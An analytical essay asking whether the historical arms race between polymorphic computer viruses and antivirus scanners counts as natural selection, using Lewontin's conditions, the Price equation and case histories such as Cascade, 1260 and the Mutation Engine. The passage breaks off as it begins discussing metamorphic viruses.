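# Polymorphic malware and antivirus removal as a case of selection for persistence

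## Computer viruses, antivirus removal and three senses of persistence

Malware is software made to damage, spy on or take over other people's computers, and antivirus software finds and removes it. The two have developed side by side since the late 1980s. Much malware has become harder to recognise over that time, and some programs look different in every copy. This history broadly resembles natural selection, in that scanners removed what they could recognise, what they missed kept spreading, and later malware was harder to remove than earlier malware. In "selection for persistence", a population comes to consist mostly of things that are hard to remove because the easily removed ones are gone. But malware is written by people who study antivirus products and copy from one another, and their work can produce the same pattern without any selection among the programs themselves.

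### What a virus is and how it copies itself

Cohen (1987) defined a virus as a program that alters other programs so that each contains "a possibly evolved copy of itself". The first viruses to infect program files spread identical copies. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes how they did this. The virus's instructions sit at the front of an ordinary program, or at the back with a jump leading to them from the front. When somebody opens the program, those instructions run first. They copy themselves into other program files and then hand control to the original program, which works as usual, so the user has no reason to suspect anything. Many viruses also stay in the computer's memory and infect whatever the user opens next. Eventually an infected program reaches another machine, on a shared diskette or over a network, and the cycle starts again.

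Some viruses are stored outside program files. Boot viruses occupy the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up. Macro viruses infect documents and use the small scripts that word processors and spreadsheets can run.

A worm runs without a host program and travels between machines over a network, usually without anybody opening a file. According to Chen and Robert's *The Evolution of Viruses and Worms*, the best-known early worm, written by a Cornell student named Robert Morris, disabled about 6,000 computers within hours in November 1988, a tenth of the Internet at the time. A Trojan horse does not copy itself, but people install it because it looks like a harmless program. NIST, the US standards institute, kept these definitions in its 2013 guide to malware incidents but warned that much malware at the time mixed the types. The difference in how they multiply still matters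 for selection, because viruses and worms copy themselves, whereas a Trojan horse multiplies only when somebody distributes more of it.

### Scan strings and removal

The first antivirus programs searched files more or less as a word processor searches for a phrase. When analysts received a new virus, they looked for a sequence of bytes that appeared in every copy and was unlikely to appear in any other program. They added this sequence, called a scan string or signature, to the scanner's list. *Fighting computer viruses* (Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues, 1997) gives a typical length of 16 to 30 bytes, out of the several thousand in a whole virus. If the antivirus program found a match, it could delete the infected file, but more often it followed instructions specific to that virus to remove the viral code and restore the original program.

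All this depends on the copies being alike. If a virus encrypts its body with a new key for each copy, a string from the body of one copy no longer matches the others. But an encrypted program cannot run until a short decryption routine unscrambles it, and at first that routine was identical in every copy. Nachenberg reports that most such routines contained at least ten to fifteen distinctive bytes, which was usually enough for a scan string. These short strings caused more false alarms because they were more likely to turn up in harmless programs.

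Polymorphic malware closes that gap by keeping its body encrypted and giving each copy a different-looking decryption routine. According to Nachenberg, some of the engines that generate these routines can produce billions of billions of billions of variants, too many for any list of fixed strings to cover. Scanner makers responded by running suspect files inside a simulated computer until the unchanging body appeared. Metamorphic malware has no unchanging body, because it rewrites all of its code each time it is copied, while still doing the same thing. Repacking is a cruder way to get a similar result. The distributor's machines wrap the same malware afresh before sending it out, so the malware itself contains no code for making the change. In 2013 NIST, discussing the toolkits attackers use to customise malware, concluded that software relying largely on signatures cannot keep up once attackers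 can send each potential victim a unique sample.

Removal pressure on a malicious program is the rate at which antivirus software and cleaning efforts eliminate its copies. It is part of what White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, call a virus's death rate, the daily probability that somebody discovers and cleans an infected machine. They define the birth rate as the daily probability that an infected machine passes the virus on. In their models, a virus can spread widely only if its birth rate exceeds its death rate, in which case infections rise until new infections and removals balance. Below that threshold, the virus may reach a few machines before it dies out. Antivirus software can therefore eliminate a virus without reaching every copy, as long as it raises the death rate above the birth rate.

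### Infections, lineages and traits

It can be hard to remove malware from one machine, to eliminate it from every machine, or to get malware writers to stop using it. Evidence for one kind of persistence is often not evidence for the others, so each needs its own name.

Infection persistence is how long a malicious program stays on one machine. An infection with the boot virus Form, which IBM's researchers first saw in an incident in 1990, could last because the virus copied itself to the hard disk and loaded again whenever the computer started. Users also often failed to notice its usual symptom, a slight clicking of the keys on the 18th of the month. Security engineers use "persistence" in a narrower sense that falls within infection persistence. MITRE's *Persistence*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, covers the methods attackers use to keep their access across restarts,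 changed credentials and other interruptions.

Lineage persistence is how long a lineage stays in circulation across many machines. A lineage is a malicious program together with all the copies and modified versions that descend from it. Conficker is an extreme case. It linked infected machines into a botnet, a network under an attacker's remote control, until defenders diverted the machines' traffic to their own server. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) still found nearly a million infected machines six years later, although the attackers had abandoned Conficker. This count doesn't measure how long any one machine had been infected, but it shows that a lineage can last for years after its authors stop working on it.

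Other lineages last because new people start using them. One is Mirai, which infects household devices such as cameras and routers. Its source code became public in September 2016, and copycat attacks followed. According to figures from the network company Cloudflare, cited in Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, Mirai-based traffic still ranked third in one broad class of flooding attacks in early 2025.

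Trait persistence is how long a technique stays in use across lineages and authors, and polymorphism is an example. Chen and Robert write that an early polymorphic virus reportedly appeared in Europe in 1989. In 1992 a virus writer known as Dark Avenger released a ready-made engine that could make any virus polymorphic. Others soon released their own, and two notable viruses of 1994, Pathogen and Queeg, came from another such engine. Once other authors had the idea, polymorphism would have persisted even if the 1989 virus had died out.

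Counting strains and counting incidents can give opposite rankings of infection techniques. Only about 10% of the DOS viruses that White and colleagues knew of in 1995 infected boot sectors, but boot viruses caused nearly 90% of incidents in the second quarter of that year. Most strains of both boot and file viruses failed to spread. Fewer than a tenth of the known viruses had turned up in a real incident among the several hundred thousand PCs that IBM monitored.

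### Authored and accidental variation

Authored variation is a difference between versions of a malicious program that a person deliberately wrote or copied in from elsewhere. The Code Red worm of July 2001 is a clear example. Its first version chose targets with a random-number generator that always started from the same value, so every infected machine probed the same list of addresses, and the worm took six days to infect 200,000 hosts. A second version appeared a week after the first was sighted and infected more than 359,000 machines within 14 hours. Chen and Robert infer that somebody had corrected the flaw in the starting value. The correction made the worm spread faster and was unrelated to scanners, so malware does not always improve in response to removal pressure.

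Accidental variation is a difference between copies that arose from copying errors, software bugs or mixing with other code. Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, mentions one case, in which two strains of a Macintosh virus combined into infections unlike either parent. These offspring usually could not reproduce. Spafford also writes that programmers are the only source of change in computer viruses. His Macintosh example is a counterexample, though a weak one because the offspring seldom reproduced.

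According to Nachenberg, a randomly altered virus would most likely crash its host program and alert the user, which is a reason to expect little from accidental changes. Chance also plays a part in the differences between copies of a polymorphic virus, but a programmer built the engine so that every result still works. Spafford therefore calls the pattern of alteration "ultimately a human product".

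### A natural experiment with no control group

In a natural experiment, events rather than a researcher expose one population to a change and leave a comparable population alone, so comparing the two shows what the change did. The ideal one for removal pressure would have scanners on one set of computers, none on a similar set, and a separate population of malware on each. The history of antivirus software includes no such case. Nobody assigned the treatment, since antivirus companies wrote scan strings for the viruses that reached them, and virus writers redesigned their viruses because they knew how scanners worked. No population stayed untreated either, because many PCs without antivirus software exchanged diskettes with PCs that had it, and the same viruses moved through both.

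Meanwhile, computers were changing. White and colleagues asked why file viruses, which had once caused around half of all incidents, had nearly disappeared by 1995 while boot viruses flourished. Antivirus software does not seem to explain the difference, because even older scanners detected all the common viruses and so should have reduced both kinds. The researchers, who made antivirus software at IBM, admitted that they would have liked to believe it was the cause.

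They attributed the difference to Windows, which most users had by then added to DOS. Windows often would not start with a typical file virus in memory, so the owner had to get rid of the virus, if necessary by reinstalling everything, perhaps without ever learning it was there. With a boot virus, Windows usually ran normally and the virus kept infecting diskettes. Boot viruses therefore survived much better than file viruses, for reasons that had little to do with scanners. Anyone who attributes a change in the malware population to antivirus removal must first rule out causes like this.

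The closest thing to a sudden increase in removal pressure came in March 1992. News reports had predicted that the Michelangelo virus would wipe hundreds of thousands or even millions of PCs on 6 March, and people queued to buy antivirus software. In the two weeks before that date, reports of all kinds of viruses rose sharply because owners were finding infections they hadn't noticed before. For a few months afterwards, reports were lower than they had been before the scare. This dip is decent evidence that cleaning reduces infections, but we can learn little from it about which kinds of virus cleaning favours, because the scare led people to remove common viruses in general, reached everyone at once and soon wore off.

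Countries differed in how hard they tried to clean up Conficker, which allows something closer to a controlled comparison. The Register (2015) quotes Asghari and colleagues as surprised and disappointed to find no evidence that the leading national programmes had made a difference. Technological development and the use of unlicensed software explained much of the variation between countries. Even a successful programme would not have shown how malware responds to removal, because nobody was maintaining Conficker any longer.

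The comparison that would settle the matter does not exist, so the evidence has to come from the details of particular changes. For each change that made malware harder to remove as removal pressure rose, we need to know what produced it and what spread it. A person may have written the change, or an error may have introduced it. It may have spread because copies that carried it escaped scanners more often than other copies did, or because other virus authors saw that it worked and adopted it. Nachenberg uses "coevolution" to describe virus authors inventing new methods as scanners improve. Spafford also describes virus authors altering viruses to get past antivirus software, but says that this is not evolution. The two hardly disagree about what happened. Whether authors who react to scanners can be part of a process of selection depends on what selection requires.

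## Theory: what would make the arms race a case of selection

### Lewontin's conditions

Biologists usually define natural selection by a short list of conditions. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) describes the list in *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) as perhaps the most commonly cited. The first condition is that individuals in a population differ from one another. The second is that individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates. The third is that fitness (success in surviving and reproducing) is heritable, meaning that parents and offspring tend to be alike in how much they contribute to later generations. A population that meets all three conditions will change.

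The list leaves out genes and other things that people associate with Darwin. Lewontin wrote that a population would evolve just as well if offspring resembled their parents for cultural reasons, and that the same principles apply to molecules, populations and whole ecosystems. He also didn't require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more food than they can use are under selection if one of them divides faster. This makes it easier to count malware as a case of selection, because two viruses can often infect the same computer without interfering with each other. Some viruses do interfere, such as DenZuk, which according to Spafford seeks out copies of the Brain virus and overwrites them.

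One of Lewontin's examples is a clean case of selection. Spiegelman and his colleagues put a molecule of RNA into a mixture containing its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Occasional copying mistakes produced new versions, and one resisted a chemical that slows copying. Ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double with the chemical present, and the resistant version took 2.0. Both took 1.0 minute without it. The resistant version therefore had an advantage only when the chemical was present. The history of antivirus software has no comparison group of malware that didn't face antivirus software, and people wrote many of the mutations.

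In 1985 Lewontin published a slightly different list, which Godfrey-Smith quotes in *Evolution and Natural Selection*. It requires offspring to inherit the traits that vary, whereas the 1970 version requires them to inherit fitness. Malware can meet the 1985 condition without meeting the 1970 one. Suppose a virus gets past scanners because no antivirus company has a scan string for it yet. Its copies inherit its exact appearance, but once an analyst has written the scan string, that appearance gets them removed, so they don't inherit its earlier success. Selection for any particular appearance is therefore likely to be short-lived. Selection for a general ability to change appearance could last longer, until antivirus makers find another way to detect the programs that have it.

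### Copies, lineages, techniques and working practices

The conditions for selection apply to a population, and there are at least four candidates. The most obvious is the population of individual copies of a virus, since a copy reproduces and a scanner can delete it. Copies of an ordinary virus are identical, so scanners have no differences to act on. Copies of a polymorphic virus do differ, and their differences may let some get past a scanner that catches others. This provides variation and differential survival, but the relevant differences aren't inherited. A copy that gets through doesn't pass on its decryption routine, so its offspring are no more likely to get through than those of any other copy.

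The virus will, however, faithfully copy an accidental change to its code from then on. If the change also helps the virus evade a scanner, individual copies meet all three conditions. Trojan horses can't meet them this way because they don't copy themselves.

Lineages are a better candidate. One scan string removes every copy that contains it, so removal pressure varies much more between lineages than within them. A lineage reproduces when someone makes a modified version that spreads separately. Spafford reports that some PC viruses had more than a dozen known variants by the early 1990s, some of which differed by only two or three instructions. Such a variant inherits nearly everything from its parent. Lineages can therefore meet the conditions, although they need a person's help to branch. Some caution seems sensible, because biologists have long argued about selection among groups of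 organisms, and Lewontin complained in 1970 that the idea had abundant theory and almost no direct evidence.

Selection on copies may also oppose selection on lineages. Lewontin describes a mould in which a mutant particle inside the cell increases relative to the normal one, even though organisms that contain only the mutant die. Something similar could happen with a computer virus. Copies that infect as many files as possible will soon outnumber slower copies of the same virus, but their lineage will probably reach an antivirus company sooner because its spread is more conspicuous.

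A technique, such as polymorphism or a particular polymorphic engine, can also vary, spread and die out. Philosophers of biology call a thing that gets copied a replicator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes an interactor as a thing that interacts as a whole with its environment and thereby causes some replicators to be copied more than others. Here the technique is the replicator, and the malicious programs that use it are the interactors. Scanners delete programs, and techniques become rarer or more common as a result. A technique reproduces when another malware author uses it, as happened with the ready-made polymorphic engines. Inheritance is nearly perfect when the author copies a whole engine and looser when he copies only the idea. However, a technique's success depends partly on what other malware authors think of it. They may adopt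 one because it is clever or fashionable, even if it does little against scanners.

Finally, selection could act on malware authors' working habits, such as rewriting a program whenever scanners start to detect it. Authors differ in these habits, and newcomers can learn them. Scanners do not remove authors, but an author whose programs never last may give up or attract few imitators. This is the weakest of the four cases, because authors can change their habits quickly, which makes inheritance unreliable, and because how long they carry on also depends on money, reputation and the police. But a habit could outlast every program made with it, so it may persist longest.

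### Breeders, farmers and antivirus makers

Lineages and techniques look like the most promising units, and both reproduce through people. Pigeons and sheep also do, to some extent, and Darwin (1859) began his argument in *The Origin of Species* with them. He distinguished two ways in which people select. In methodical selection, a breeder has a particular result in mind. Sheep breeders in Saxony put their merinos on a table and studied them three times, months apart, marking and classing each animal so as to breed only from the very best. In unconscious selection, people keep the best animals they can get without intending to change the breed. A man who owns pointers breeds from his best dogs, and over centuries this practice alters the breed. Darwin also describes two flocks of Leicester sheep that were bred purely from the same original stock for more than fifty years and came to look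 like different varieties, though neither owner had intended it.

Neither kind of selection describes what antivirus makers do. Even the owner of the pointers likes the dogs he keeps, and Darwin remarks that domestic breeds are adapted to "man's use or fancy". Antivirus makers would rather have no malware at all, and the malware that survives is what they failed to catch.

Darwin wrote that once a plant variety is well established, seed-raisers go over the beds and pull up the "rogues", the plants that deviate from the standard, rather than picking out the best plants. This makes the bed more uniform. Antivirus scanners also work by elimination, but they remove the programs that match a known pattern and leave the ones that deviate from it, so scanning should make the surviving malware less like the listed scan strings.

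Pesticide resistance is a closer parallel. When a farmer sprays a field, the insects that survive are disproportionately the ones that the poison affects least. They breed, and after enough generations the spray no longer works well. The farmer has selected for resistance without wanting it. Lewontin similarly describes chemotherapy as an addition to the environment that selects against dividing cells. The parallel holds for antivirus removal, but insects cannot study the pesticide. The spray kills them all if none has any resistance, whereas a virus's author can still write a version that the scanner misses after it has caught every existing copy.

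Some malware authors are much closer to Darwin's breeders. One who makes many variants and keeps those that last is practising methodical selection. One who just keeps developing the programs that are still spreading resembles Darwin's man with the pointers. "Artificial selection" seems to fit both cases, because a person is choosing among existing variants. The term does not cover an author who thinks of a new way to hide and writes it. Breeders have to wait for variation to appear, as Darwin noted when he wrote that "nature gives successive variations; man adds them up", but a programmer can both create variations and add them up.

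### Guided variation

The essay *Viruses Are Good for You* calls computer viruses "products not of nature but of culture". Researchers who study cultural evolution call the kind of change that programmers make guided variation, in which a person learns something from others, alters it in a direction that seems better, and passes on the altered version. For example, a cook who finds an inherited recipe too salty can teach her children to use less salt, and the recipe changes without the families who use the salty version having to die out. The corrected second version of Code Red also looks like guided variation, if somebody fixed the worm's random-number generator on purpose.

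Selection changes the proportions of existing variants, so it cannot act on a trait that no program has. Guided variation can introduce such a trait, and it can also change a whole population at once, without removing anything, if every author makes the same improvement. But authors can be wrong about what will help, and selection may then sort good guesses from bad ones.

Borrowing a technique falls between invention and selection. When a virus author notices that a rival's virus has lasted and borrows its polymorphic engine, he chooses among existing techniques, as a breeder would, and adds his choice to a program that lacked it. This is selection among techniques, but not among lineages, because he has changed one lineage by hand.

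Removal pressure can make malware harder to remove through selection among lineages, when scanners delete the programs that are easy to recognise. It can also do so without such selection, when malware writers change their programs in response to the deletions.

### The Price equation

A formula named after George Price, who worked on the mathematics of evolution, separates the two routes:

Δz̄ = Cov(w,z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

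Here the population consists of lineages, and the trait z is 1 if a lineage alters its own appearance and 0 if it doesn't. The average, z̄, is the share of lineages that self-alter, and Δz̄ is the change in that share over some period. Fitness, w, is the number of lineages that each original lineage has left at the end of the period, and w̄ is the average of w. In the simplest case, w is 1 if a lineage survives and 0 if it disappears.

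Cov(w,z), the covariance of fitness and the trait, measures selection among lineages. It is positive if self-altering lineages survive more often than the rest, zero if there is no difference, and negative if they survive less often. E(wΔz) measures change within lineages. It is the average of Δz, the change in a lineage's trait from start to end, counting only lineages that leave something behind.

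Suppose that 10 of 100 malware lineages alter their own code. Over a year, 80% of those 10 survive, compared with 40% of the other 90. Malware authors then add self-alteration to a quarter of the surviving lineages that lack it.

| Stage | Self-altering lineages | Plain lineages | Self-altering share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| After removal | 8 | 36 | 18.2% |
| After authors' changes | 17 | 27 | 38.6% |

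Of the 100 lineages, 44 survive, so w̄ is 0.44. The covariance is the average of w times z, 0.08, minus the product of the two averages, 0.44 × 0.10, which gives 0.036. Dividing by 0.44 gives 0.082, or 8.2 percentage points. Authors change 9 of the original 100 lineages, so E(wΔz) is 0.09. Dividing by 0.44 gives 0.205, or 20.5 points. The share rises by 28.6 points after rounding, and selection accounts for less than a third of the rise, even though self-altering lineages were twice as likely to survive.

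With the same survival rates and no help from malware authors, the ratio of self-altering to plain lineages would double every year, from 10:90 to 20:90, 40:90 and 80:90. The self-altering share would rise from 10% to 18.2%, 30.8% and 47.1%. After three years, selection alone would have raised the share by more than selection and authorship together did in one year. If no lineage had been self-altering at the start, the share would have stayed at zero however long selection continued.

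The answer also depends on whether we count lineages or techniques as the things that reproduce. If we count techniques in the same invented example, self-alteration starts with 10 instances and ends with 17, because 8 survive and authors copy the technique into 9 more programs. The plain design starts with 90 and ends with 27. The fitness of self-alteration is therefore 1.7 and that of the plain design is 0.3. All 28.6 points of the rise fall in the covariance term, since every copy of a technique is like its parent. Selection thus explains the whole rise if we count techniques, but less than a third of it if we count lineages. Counting lineages is more useful for working out how much change came from human authors, because it keeps their contribution separate.

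The formula only tallies changes, so it can't show why self-altering lineages survived more often. Scanners may have missed them, or they may have been written by more skilful authors whose programs would have done well anyway. The term for changes within lineages also doesn't distinguish authored from accidental variation, so a copying error that made a program self-alter would count the same as a deliberate addition. A program written from scratch has no parent, so it doesn't fit into either term. We would have to count such programs separately, and with malware there could be a lot of them.

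### Whether changes in appearance can matter

The invented case assumes that self-alteration helps a lineage survive. In *Darwin Inside the Machines*, Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) argue that self-alteration can't produce the differences that selection needs. They distinguish cryptic variation, which changes how a program looks but not what it does, from functional variation, which changes what it does. In their view, polymorphic and metamorphic viruses produce only the cryptic kind. Copies that look different still infect, spread and do damage in the same way, so they should have the same reproductive success.

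They support this with a thought experiment about detection. Suppose antivirus software recognises a virus by its behaviour, for example by what it does to other files. Every copy does the same thing, so the detector catches them all, however many billions of appearances they have. Such a population varies a lot but still goes extinct as a unit. If some copies behaved differently, a few of them might get through.

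This seems right for a detector that responds only to behaviour. But Iliopoulos and colleagues go further and say that computer viruses will never show differential fitness without functional variation. That is too strong, because a scanner that searches for a string checks what a program's code looks like, so it can remove one program and miss another that does exactly the same thing. They themselves mention a virus that most scanners missed after an accidental change to a nonessential part of its code, although it still replicated as before.

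Whether a difference affects survival depends on the environment as well as the program. The resistant RNA had no advantage until the experimenters added the chemical. Similarly, a change in a program's appearance can determine whether one detector catches it but make no difference to another. The terms "cryptic" and "functional" are still useful, as long as we don't assume that cryptic changes never affect survival.

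The argument better describes what happened once detection improved. A changing decryption routine lost much of its advantage when scanners began to run suspect files in a simulated computer. Spafford, writing in the middle of this transition, says that scanners can't detect polymorphic viruses and shortly afterwards that scanners with more elaborate checks may find most of them. The advantage probably shrank at different times against different antivirus products.

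In a variant of the invented case, everybody has a behaviour-based detector and 40% of both kinds of lineage survive. Removal then leaves 4 self-altering lineages and 36 plain ones, so the self-altering share stays at 10% and the covariance is zero. If authors still add self-alteration to a quarter of the plain survivors, 13 of the 40 lineages are self-altering, or 32.5%. This is close to the 38.6% in the original case, even though there has been no selection among lineages. Authors might add the technique out of habit, or because some of their targets still use old scanners. A rising share of self-altering malware is therefore poor evidence of selection unless we also know how well the plain lineages survived.

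Iliopoulos and colleagues thought malware could evolve in the full sense if it had functional variation. They answered the objection that there hasn't been enough time by citing a laboratory population of bacteria that gained the ability to feed on citrate after about 31,500 generations. They estimated that computer viruses, which reproduce much faster, could go through that many generations within weeks. But they accepted that ordinary program code faces a serious obstacle, because almost every random change breaks it, and they wrote that self-evolving malware had yet to appear.

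### Arguments over whether viruses evolve

Spafford's view that viruses don't evolve rests partly on a similar idea about function. He takes "evolve" to mean a change in function or attributes, and he treats polymorphism as random change in structure. He thought somebody could conceivably program a virus to evolve, but expected it to be far larger than the programs it infected and probably larger than the operating system, so few computers could run it. Iliopoulos and colleagues thought he had dismissed the possibility too quickly.

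His other reason is that programmers make the changes. Spafford anticipates the reply that outside causes, such as background radiation, also change living things, and answers that the difference is still worth noting. It is, but it doesn't rule out selection, because Lewontin's conditions apply to variation from any source, including deliberate changes by programmers. If programmers release a hundred new viruses and scanners eliminate all but the five that are hardest to recognise, selection has occurred among the hundred.

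Authorship does affect how much selection explains. Radiation produces mutations without regard to what an organism needs, so if a population becomes better adapted, it is mainly because the unfit were removed. Programmers make changes that they expect to work. If ninety-five of the hundred new viruses were already hard to recognise when they were released, scanners could raise that share only slightly by removing the other five. I therefore read Spafford's point as a claim about the relative size of the two terms in the Price equation, and that claim might well be correct.

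Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, reached the same conclusion as Spafford for a different reason. Ray was a biologist who built a virtual computer in which self-copying programs could mutate and evolve. He wrote that computer viruses and worms were capable of self-replication "but fortunately, not evolution". He argued that the machine code of real computers is too brittle, because working programs are such a tiny fraction of possible programs that almost any random change stops a program from working.

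Yet Ray also kept his experiments on a virtual computer partly for safety. He warned that programs evolving in real machine code might become viruses or worms that were hard to eradicate because they kept changing. He acknowledged that brittleness might make this danger moot. But his argument about brittleness concerns random changes. A programmer can alter a virus without breaking it, so brittleness does not prevent selection among versions that people have written.

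Mark Ludwig, a physicist who wrote computer viruses, took the opposite side in *Computer Viruses, Artificial Life and Evolution* (1993), arguing that viruses could evolve but only in a limited way. According to the biologist Gert Korthof, who reviewed the book on his website *Was Darwin Wrong?*, Ludwig distinguished reactive from creative evolution. In reactive evolution, a population responds to the pressures of its environment. Ludwig argued that this creates no new information, because selection brings in the information from outside. Creative evolution would produce information not already in the environment, and Ludwig denied that it occurs.

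Korthof replied that the distinction "melts away", because responding to the environment is what natural selection is. A visitor from another planet could learn something about the Earth's atmosphere from the bodies of birds, bats and insects. In an abstract sense, aerodynamics put that information there, but it got there through heritable variation and selection. The three groups also fly with quite different anatomy, which the laws of aerodynamics alone would not explain.

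Korthof's argument seems stronger. The distinction also groups together cases of malware that we need to keep apart. A virus might come to contain information about scanners because scanners had deleted all its relatives, or because its author had disassembled a scanner. Ludwig would have to call both cases reactive.

Korthof did accept that Ludwig had shown that computer viruses can evolve. A table in *Similarities and Dissimilarities of Computer Viruses and Biological Viruses* (Korthof, 2006) lists Darwinian evolution as a potential similarity and creation by humans as a difference. The two are compatible, because a person can write the original virus and copying errors can change its descendants.

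Ludwig answered the review in *Mark Ludwig: Intelligent Design Theorist - Fact or Fiction?* (Ludwig, 2006). He warned that viruses might one day evolve explosively, within hours or days, and that scanners would make matters worse. He argued that because no scanner can be perfect, scanners could only drive the process, never stop it. He called computer security specialists "die-hard creationists" for assuming that every virus they would ever meet had a human author. In comments inserted into the text, Korthof pointed out that Ludwig did not defend the distinction between reactive and creative evolution.

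The accusation is a fair challenge, since an analyst who assumes a human author may not look for accidental changes. The forecast is harder to accept because, in the models of White and colleagues, a scanner can eliminate a virus without being perfect, and removal can favour resistant variants only if some exist. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how often random changes produce a working virus that scanners miss. Ludwig conceded that there was no science that could determine whether large-scale evolution could begin among computer viruses.

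## The historical record: who made each move and countermove

Virus writers first adopted encryption, then polymorphism and metamorphism, and malware distributors later turned to repacking. Meanwhile, antivirus makers changed their scanners. If the changes in malware were responses to removal pressure, each should have defeated a detection method already in use, and there should be some sign that its author intended this. It is usually easy to show that somebody wrote a change, because a working decryption routine doesn't appear in a program by accident. Motives are harder to establish, since few virus writers explained themselves and most surviving accounts come from people who worked against them.

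### Cascade and encryption

Cascade, a DOS virus of the late 1980s, was one of the first to encrypt itself, with a different key for each copy. Help Net Security's *The Evolution of Self-Defense Technologies in Malware*, a survey from about 2007, describes Cascade as the first virus to try to defend itself against antivirus programs. The encryption gave it little protection, because scanner makers could take their scan strings from its unchanging decryption routine. Nachenberg describes a further check, called x-raying, which dealt with the false alarms that such short strings caused. When a scanner found a suspicious routine, it tried to decrypt the virus as if it used one of a few simple encryption schemes, then looked for the known virus underneath. This often worked, and by 1997 scanners had little trouble with encrypted viruses.

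Somebody clearly wrote Cascade's encryption, but the survey infers the motive from the encryption's effect. *Evolution and Detection of Polymorphic and Metamorphic Malwares* (Sharma and Sahay, 2014) says that malware authors also encrypt their programs to slow down analysts and to stop other people from tampering with the code. Cascade's author may have had any of these motives.

### 1260 and the changing decryption routine

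Once scanners searched for decryption routines, the obvious next move was to vary the routine. Histories usually credit this to Mark Washburn's virus 1260, although Chen and Robert mention a report of a polymorphic virus in Europe in 1989. Fridrik Skulason analyzed 1260 in Virus Bulletin (March 1990). He found a decryption routine much like Cascade's, but with a random number of useless instructions scattered among the working ones. The virus could also reorder the working instructions where the order made no difference. Infected programs all shared at most three consecutive bytes, far too few for a scan string.

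Skulason could still tell scanner makers what to look for. Every infected program started with a jump to a point 1,260 bytes before its end, and the working instructions always lay within the first 39 bytes of the virus. A scanner could check for both only if its maker wrote a small program to do so. In *1990 The Game Gets More Complex*, Dr. Solomon Software, an antivirus company, recalled that many of its competitors couldn't do this. They had been getting their scan strings from Virus Bulletin, from IBM's scanner or by taking apart other products, and none of these sources could supply a string for the 1260 virus. Two years later, many products still missed Washburn's viruses. Removal pressure on these viruses therefore depended heavily on which scanner a computer's owner had bought.

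The evidence of authorship is unusually good for 1260, which descends from an older virus called Vienna. Skulason could identify the version of Vienna because 1260 contains the same deliberate alterations as a listing printed in a book by Ralf Burger. We therefore know both 1260, which alters itself, and its parent, which does not, and we know that a person wrote the changes between them. In the Price equation, this is change within a lineage, not selection among lineages.

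The evidence of motive is weaker. Skulason thought that if any virus had been designed to cause trouble for antivirus authors, "it must be this one". The virus also disabled the tools that analysts use to run a program one step at a time, which supports his reading. But he inferred this purpose from the virus's design and didn't name Washburn.

### The Mutation Engine

Washburn published his source code, and Dr. Solomon Software expected imitators to use it. As far as the company could tell, nobody did, although many virus writers used the idea and so had to write their own code for it. Nachenberg says that a complex polymorphic virus could take weeks or months to create, and that the part that generates decryption routines is usually far more complicated than the rest of the virus.

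Dark Avenger's Mutation Engine, released in 1992, let other virus writers make polymorphic viruses without knowing how to write the encryption or decryption code. They attached the engine to an ordinary virus, and each time the virus was about to infect a file, the engine encrypted a copy of it and wrote a new decryption routine to match. In 1990 Skulason had noticed a similar effect with published virus listings. Writing a new virus from scratch took a competent programmer, but a novice with a well-explained listing could produce one in a day or two.

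Virus writers shared techniques through bulletin boards, which people dialled into to exchange files. In 1990 somebody in Bulgaria opened one for trading viruses. Anyone who uploaded a virus could download another, and anyone who uploaded a new one got full access. Dark Avenger posted source code so that others could learn from it. Because the reward was for novelty, a virus that had never infected a stranger's computer could get its author as much access as one that had survived for years. Techniques could therefore spread among virus writers whether or not they worked against scanners.

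These accounts include no statement from Dark Avenger about the purpose of the engine. One version of an earlier virus, also called Dark Avenger, searched each program the user opened for the copyright notice of Vesselin Bontchev, a Bulgarian antivirus author. If it found the notice, it froze the computer, so that Bontchev's software seemed to be at fault. Because the target's name is in the code, this is better evidence of motive than any analyst's inference, though it concerns a different program from the engine.

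Ször and Ferrie, in *Hunting For Metamorphic*, report that Bontchev tested scanners on viruses that used the engine and found that most missed some infected files, occasionally as many as 10%. They point out that these misses can accumulate. Suppose a virus infects every clean file between scans, the scanner always misses one new infection in ten, and the owner replaces every detected file from a clean backup. After the first scan, 10% of the files carry an infection that the scanner can't detect. That share rises to 19% after the second scan, 27% after the third, and about 90% after the 22nd.

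In this example, removal leaves the computer full of copies that the scanner missed. But those copies don't pass on the decryption routines that let them escape, so the scanner still catches nine in ten of the new copies.

A shared engine also had a disadvantage for its users. Nachenberg describes detection programs that looked for the kind of instructions a particular engine produced. A good one could detect every virus that used the engine, including viruses the scanner maker had never seen, so otherwise unrelated lineages became vulnerable to the same program.

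### Emulation

Antivirus companies at first wrote a detection program by hand for each complex polymorphic virus. These programs required a thorough analysis of the virus, slowed the scanner and often produced false alarms. In the two years before Nachenberg wrote in January 1997, several companies had switched to generic decryption, which runs suspect files in a simulated computer. While the virus decrypts itself, the scanner regularly searches the simulated memory for scan strings. The simulation keeps the virus away from the real computer.

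It is hard to decide how long a scanner should run each file. Most files are clean, so a scanner that ran each one for five minutes would be too slow to use, but one that stopped after fifteen instructions might miss a virus whose decryption routine started with instructions that do nothing. Nachenberg compares the problem to Turing's halting problem, in which no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish. He says that antivirus researchers hadn't agreed on the best design and that each product had its own.

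The motive for this countermove is fully documented, since Nachenberg worked for the antivirus company Symantec and explained what the technique was for. With it, an analyst could add detection for a new polymorphic engine within minutes or hours, while a virus writer might still spend months creating one. Ször and Ferrie add that many new polymorphic viruses were too buggy to spread among ordinary users, and that most scanners of the early 2000s handled polymorphic viruses fairly easily.

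Some scanners did not last that long. Ször and Ferrie write that DOS polymorphic viruses ended some products and macro viruses ended others. Their account directly reports differential survival, but among scanners rather than viruses.

### Metamorphism and the move to Windows

Metamorphic viruses have no unchanging body for an emulator to expose. According to Ször and Ferrie, a scanner can take a snapshot of a whole decrypted polymorphic virus in memory at some point while it runs, but a complex metamorphic virus never reaches such a point.

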